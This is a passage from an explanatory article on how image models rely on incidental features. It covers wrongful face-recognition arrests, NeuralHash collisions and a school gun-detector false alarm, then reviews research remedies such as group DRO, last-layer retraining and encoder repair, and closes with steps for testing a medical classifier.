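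In January 2026, police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a face recognition error. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they still took him into custody. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the police had his photo only because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, and that they have now taken a second photo.

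Choudhury fears that this will lead to more arrests, and a simple calculation supports his concern. If false matches occur once in a million comparisons and police run a million searches, each person in the gallery would be falsely matched once on average, while people outside it cannot appear in the results.

A threshold does not prevent such arrests either. In 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, alerted guards that Jason Killinger might be a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The software reportedly rated the match as 100% certain. A police officer arrested Killinger even though his driving licence showed a different name. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

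### Treating a match as a lead

Defenders of face search can fairly say that its results are only leads and that the police made the worst mistakes in these cases. A list of eight candidates can help solve a crime even if seven are wrong, as long as investigators check all eight. Vendors warn customers not to rely on a match alone, and according to the complaint in the Lipps case, the policies of North Dakota and the West Fargo police forbid doing so.

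In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint says the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

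That rule did not protect Osorio, so a written policy is not enough. The search selects people because they look like the suspect, so an officer or witness who agrees that the faces look alike provides little corroboration. Evidence about where the person was, such as payment records or phone locations, is much more useful because it doesn't depend on the face.

Dillon is one of at least 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested because police relied on incorrect face search results. This count probably misses some cases, and an error rate can't be calculated from it without knowing the number of searches. According to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Maryland police concealed their use of a face search when they applied for a warrant to arrest Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail.

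### Unrelated photos with the same code

Large collections cause false matches in other kinds of image search too. In 2021, Apple proposed checking users' photos against a database of known child sexual abuse images. Its program, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to reduce each image to a 96-bit code. Copies of an image should have the same code even after small changes such as resizing, and unrelated images should have different codes.

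Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, searched ImageNet's photos for different images with the same code and found two such pairs, none of them altered to match. A passage from the post in Hugo Hacker News' *ImageNet contains naturally occurring Apple NeuralHash collisions* (2021) gives the number of photos searched as 1,431,168 and the rate as two in two trillion pairs. This counts every pair twice, so the rate is about two in one trillion.

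This is far more matches than chance alone would produce. If 96-bit codes were spread evenly over all possible values, the probability of even one match among a trillion pairs would be less than one in 10^16. NeuralHash must give some unrelated images similar or identical codes, although the program may lose the information that distinguishes them when it reduces the embedding to bits, rather than in the encoder itself.

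Dwyer assumed a database of 20,000 images. At two matches per trillion pairs, a billion innocent photos would produce about 40 false matches. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two matching pairs and assumes that personal photos resemble those in ImageNet.

MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's statement that outsiders had examined a different version of NeuralHash from the one it would use for detection. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* again reported unaltered images with identical codes, and Apple told them it had reproduced their results. They describe their work as the first to demonstrate such matches, but Dwyer's post had reported some five years earlier.

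### A snack bag flagged as a gun

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that scans images from the district's security cameras for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert applies the same test to a very large number of images, although it does not search a gallery as a face search does.

The cause of the error is still uncertain. The company blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that a state inspector concluded the perceived threat was the movement of Allen's hand, not the bag. Either explanation would fit a shortcut, because lighting, colour and hand movement are all incidental to whether an object is a gun, but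 nobody has published a test that changes one of them at a time. The inspector found no bias in the system, but Allen's grandfather still believes racial bias played a part.

The system produced 12 false alerts a day, according to a lawyer for Allen and three friends in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. Across the 9,500 cameras the inspector counted, that is only about one false alert per camera every two years. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. That amounts to a low alert threshold, which is defensible only if the human review works.

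The review worked at first. According to the school district's timeline in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, pointed guns at Allen, and handcuffed and searched him. The district initially said the principal had not known about the cancellation. The students' complaint, filed in November 2026, alleges that the alert's original recipients had received an automatic cancellation notice, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

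## How can a model be made to use the essential features?

Developers can make a network rely more on essential features, but they usually have to supply information that the training labels leave out. They may know which incidental feature each training photo contains, they may know only where the object is, or they may know neither. Most of the remedies below counteract training that rewards incidental features. They don't remove the cone effect, and a remedy that changes only the last layer can't restore details that the encoder has discarded.

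### Training with labels for the incidental feature

In Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, every photo has a label for its background as well as its bird. The combinations of bird and background form four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 training photos, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little effect on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is worst:

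max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples.

Sagawa and colleagues do this with group weights that start out equal. In each round, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network, counting each group's examples in proportion to the group's weight. If η is 1 and the four losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2, one round raises the last group's weight from 25% to 66%. A smaller η makes the shift more gradual.

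This doesn't work reliably if the network memorises its training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent memorisation by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
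| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Ordinary training works badly under the same settings that help group DRO, because a network that can't fit every example minimizes its average loss by making its errors in the smallest group.

Models also overfit small groups more. With the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test photos than on training photos for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. If C is too large, the large groups do worse instead.

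After further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. Drawing equally often from each group reached 88.0% and 95.1%, so most of the worst-group gain came from balancing the groups. But on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, equal drawing reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

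The main drawback of group DRO is the labelling it requires. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that it needs a group label for every training example. Wrong labels are another problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if one group has far more of them than the others, the network either overfits to the errors or never reaches equal losses across groups. Training would keep adding weight to that group even though its loss can fall further only if the network fits the wrong labels.

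### Replacing only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds, needs far fewer group labels. They keep the trained encoder and fit a new last layer to a small set of examples balanced across the groups, using a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. The examples should be new to the encoder, because reusing its training examples worked considerably less well.

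The table compares this method with ordinary training and with published results for group DRO. It covers the tasks with bird photos, celebrity photos and pairs of sentences, as well as toxic comment detection, where features such as mentions of a religion are incidental.

| Task | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, new last layer |
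|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Neither remedy is clearly better. The ordinary network scores 74.9% on Waterbirds in these tests, compared with 63.7% in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, so a difference of a point or two between methods from different papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

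The new layer can still use a shortcut, because the encoder still records the incidental features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer also leaves every embedding unchanged, so a similarity search that uses the encoder will return the same results as before, including the matches based on grass.

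### Knowing only where the object is

If developers know the object's location but have no labels for the background, they can cut the object out and paste it onto random backgrounds. The background then no longer predicts the label. In the ImageNet-9 experiments, training a whole network this way greatly improved its accuracy on random backgrounds but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation and avoids most of that loss. Kirichenko and colleagues kept an encoder trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to a mixture of ordinary and pasted photos. The new layer did significantly better than one fitted only to ordinary photos on random backgrounds and on backgrounds taken from paintings, with only a small drop on ordinary photos. The encoder already had the necessary features, since the comparison network scored 92% on objects against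 black backgrounds and 86% on objects against random ones. The new layer gave only a small improvement on images such as drawings and sculptures, which differ from photos in more than their backgrounds.

Masking, or covering the background with a plain colour, removes the shortcut more completely but works only if the images the system receives after training are masked too. The network trained on birds against plain grey did much worse on the usual Waterbirds photos. A deployed system would need a second program to find the object, and that program's mistakes would affect the results. Masking also removes scenery that could help identify a blurred animal.

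### Guessing the groups from a first model's errors

When nobody has labelled the background or located the object, a network's own errors can indicate which training examples contradict a shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains a first network for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it gets wrong. The method then trains a second network on the full training set, with each of those examples repeated many times.

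Waterbirds shows why this can work. It has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A first network that used only the background would misclassify exactly the 240 birds on the wrong background. Counting each of these 19 times gives 3,496 landbirds on water and 1,064 waterbirds on land. Each kind of bird is then about equally common on land and water, so the background no longer helps to tell them apart.

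In practice, the first network makes other errors too, and if it trains for too long, it makes almost no errors on the training data. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) lists this overfitting as a way the method can fail. Across four tasks, Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

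"Just Train Twice" still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. The method therefore needs fewer group labels, but someone must still know which incidental feature to label. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have such a validation set should use it to fit the model as well as to tune it. In their comparison, this gave 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, while "Just Train Twice" reached 86.7%.

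### Choosing a better prompt

Rewording the class descriptions given to CLIP and similar models can change their answers without any training. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 80 templates such as "a photo of a [class]". For each photo and template, it computes the photo's cosine similarity with every class and subtracts the lowest from the highest. It then classifies the photo using the template with the largest difference. It needs no labels and no list of incidental features.

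The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for five vision-language models.

| Model | Standard method | Random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP, B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| CLIP, L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 42.6% |
| Average | 36.7% | 40.1% | 44.9% |

Using a random template gives almost half of SAGE's average gain over the standard method. SAGE did worse than a random template with ResNet-50, and worse than the standard method with ALIGN. Its worst-group accuracy in telling waterbirds from landbirds was below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with every model. It did better on hair colour, where it raised average worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 80.6%.

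The theoretical argument for SAGE is also weak. Ye and colleagues reason that a template affected by a spurious correlation gives the two classes similar scores, so a large difference should indicate an unaffected template. But in their proof, the spurious correlation pushes the probability of the right class towards zero, which would make the difference large. A template that responds strongly to land could therefore be selected and confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird. The rule does have some empirical support, since templates with larger differences tended to have better worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photos.

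### What data alone cannot settle

Methods that guess the groups have to assume something about which features are incidental. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the essential feature, even with unlimited data. Their example uses digits that are either red or green and data pooled from two sources, called environments. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different worlds could produce these figures:

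| | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is essential, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is essential, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is essential, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is essential, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, pooled equally | 75% | 85% |

Within each environment, the two features' errors are independent. Shape and colour therefore both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pooled examples in either world, and the other combinations of agreement and disagreement are also equally common in the two worlds. Since the pooled data are identical, no algorithm can use them to tell the worlds apart. If the examples came with environment labels, the essential feature would be easy to identify, because it is the one that is equally reliable in both environments.

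Lin and colleagues then trained networks on digit images from each world and tested them where the incidental feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Two of the methods try to identify which examples contradict the shortcut. A third, invariant risk minimisation, uses the environment labels to search for features that support the same classifier in every environment.

| Method | Shape is essential | Colour is essential |
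|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure (guesses) | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (guesses) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (has labels) | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference seems to solve the problem when shape is essential, which is the version researchers normally test. It works by treating whatever the first network relies on as a shortcut. When colour is essential, this assumption is false, and the method turns a network that worked fairly well into one that relies on the incidental feature. "Just Train Twice" relies on a similar assumption when it gives extra weight to a first network's errors.

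A model can learn to use the essential features without a full set of environment labels. Lin and colleagues use additional information about each example, such as the date or place of a photo, to divide the data into environments between which a feature's reliability varies as much as possible. This worked about as well as using the true environment labels, but it requires the spurious correlation to vary with the date or place.

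### Repairing the representation

Changing the encoder itself can help every classifier and search system that uses it. As described earlier, Kauffmann and colleagues undid the effect of an added logo on CLIP by removing the feature maps that responded most to text. The removal did not reduce accuracy on the original truck photos, which was 85.0% before and 85.2% after. But the same change would probably be harmful for a task such as reading road signs, where text is essential.

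They also repaired the factory inspection systems that responded to fine background noise. They did this by blurring images before the comparison. Changing how images were resized had lowered one system's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. With the blur, the system scored 0.94 with the original resizing and 0.93 with the changed resizing. PatchCore, a more advanced system that uses a deep network, improved from 0.85 to 0.96 under the changed conditions. In both repairs, the researchers knew what to remove because they had first examined which features affected the scores most.

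In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported a broader fix for ten encoders of tissue images. Further training raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures how much an image's nearest neighbours match it in tissue rather than in hospital. The table shows seven of the encoders. The last two columns give average scores on 63 tasks that use whole slides, such as predicting mutations and survival.

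| Encoder | Index before | Index after | Index on Camelyon before | Index on Camelyon after | Slide tasks before | Slide tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
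| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 54.0 | 55.8 |

The repair also worked on lymph-node images from five hospitals that were not part of the further training. Before the repair, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's embeddings grouped these images partly by hospital and not by whether the tissue contained a tumour. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters' agreement with hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01 after the repair, and their agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Unlike a new last layer, the repair changes which images have similar embeddings.

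For one encoder, changing the scanner seemed to shift all embeddings by roughly the same amount. Subtracting each scanner's average embedding might therefore help, much as subtracting an average embedding can reduce the cone effect. The paper argues that this would only partly work, because further training improved matching between scanners many layers before the output.

These results come from researchers at Waiv, the company that developed the method, and the paper's main text does not describe the training recipe. Waiv has released two of the repaired encoders, so other groups can at least test those. On average there was no trade-off, as the paper claims, but a few encoders did slightly worse on one of the three sets of performance tests. The paper also acknowledges that the index does not directly measure how much accuracy a diagnostic model loses at a new hospital.

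### When a remedy creates new errors

Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose that every training photo shows either sand in harsh sunlight or grass in soft light, and that this setting matches the animal (camels on sand, cows on grass) 95% of the time. Together, the ground and light add 2.94 to the log-odds for the matching animal, and a network might give 1.47 to each. The animal's shape, which is right 90% of the time, adds 2.20. For a cow on grass in harsh sunlight, the shape and ground add 2.20 + 1.47 for cow and the light adds 1.47 for camel, so the network labels it correctly.

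Suppose the developers paste the animals onto random ground and train the model again. The ground no longer predicts the label, but the light on each animal's body still does, so the model gives the light the full 2.94. The same cow now scores 2.20 for cow and 2.94 for camel. Randomizing the ground caused this error, and a test that varied only the ground would not reveal it. In the experiment with coloured digits, environment inference caused a similar problem by replacing an essential feature with a shortcut.

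Removing useful evidence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points, assuming that 95% of birds stay on their usual background. On any mixture of the four groups, the retrained network would be at least 92.9% accurate, while the original could fall to 74.9%. It is therefore reasonable to accept the loss if the mixture in use is unknown, but not if it will stay the same.

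Sometimes the loss of accuracy is much larger. As described earlier, training a ResNet-50 only on ImageNet pictures with altered textures made it rely far more on shape, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for a network trained on those photos. Training on both kinds of picture gave an accuracy of 74.6%, but the network classified by shape only 34.7% of the time when shape and texture conflicted.

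### Testing a high-stakes classifier

Developers still need to test a model after applying any remedy, and each test can miss something that another may catch. The developer of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could proceed as follows.

1. List the incidental features that might predict the diagnosis, such as the hospital, the machine, the ward, metal markers and tubes. Doctors and technicians can suggest features that a programmer would not think of. Training a second network to predict each feature from the image checks whether the image reveals it, as Zech and colleagues did for the hospital. But a feature can be visible in the image without affecting the diagnosis, and the list will omit anything that nobody suspects.

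2. Change one listed feature at a time, with a control edit for comparison, and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. This test can miss two cues that substitute for each other, since removing either one leaves the other in place. Some features, such as a patient's age, are also hard to edit.

3. Report accuracy for the worst combination of diagnosis and incidental feature, along with the number of images in each group. Small groups make this figure unreliable. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 16 groups and each has 50 test images, chance alone will typically put the lowest result near 82%. To be 95% confident that a group's error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 images from it without a single error. The images must also be separate from those used to choose the remedy or its settings.

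4. Test at hospitals that supplied no training data, and report each one separately. Pooling them can hide a failure, as it did with the COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built. Outside testing can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere. A drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause either, because the new hospital may simply have patients who are harder to diagnose.

5. Inspect what drives the answers. For a system that compares images, BiLRP can show which pairs of regions contribute most to a similarity score. For a classifier, a saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced the output. These methods can reveal features that were missing from the list, but they should suggest new swap tests, not replace them.

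A saliency map shows where the evidence is but doesn't identify it. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may be using signs of pneumonia or the brightness that a particular machine gives to lung tissue. In the factory example, pixel maps attributed most of the score to real defects. Kauffmann and colleagues had to separate coarse patterns from fine ones to find that the rest came mainly from fine noise. A few persuasive maps may also be unrepresentative, and highlighting a region does not prove that changing it would change the network's answer.

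6. Let the system return no answer or no match, and measure how often it does so for each group. Developers should set the threshold using images for which no answer is right, as well as ordinary ones. This catches inputs that resemble nothing in training, but not a strong match on an incidental feature. The toy classifier from the beginning gave a teapot a top score of 0.5 and gave the cow on sand a score of 3 for "camel". A threshold of 1 would reject the teapot and still accept the false camel.
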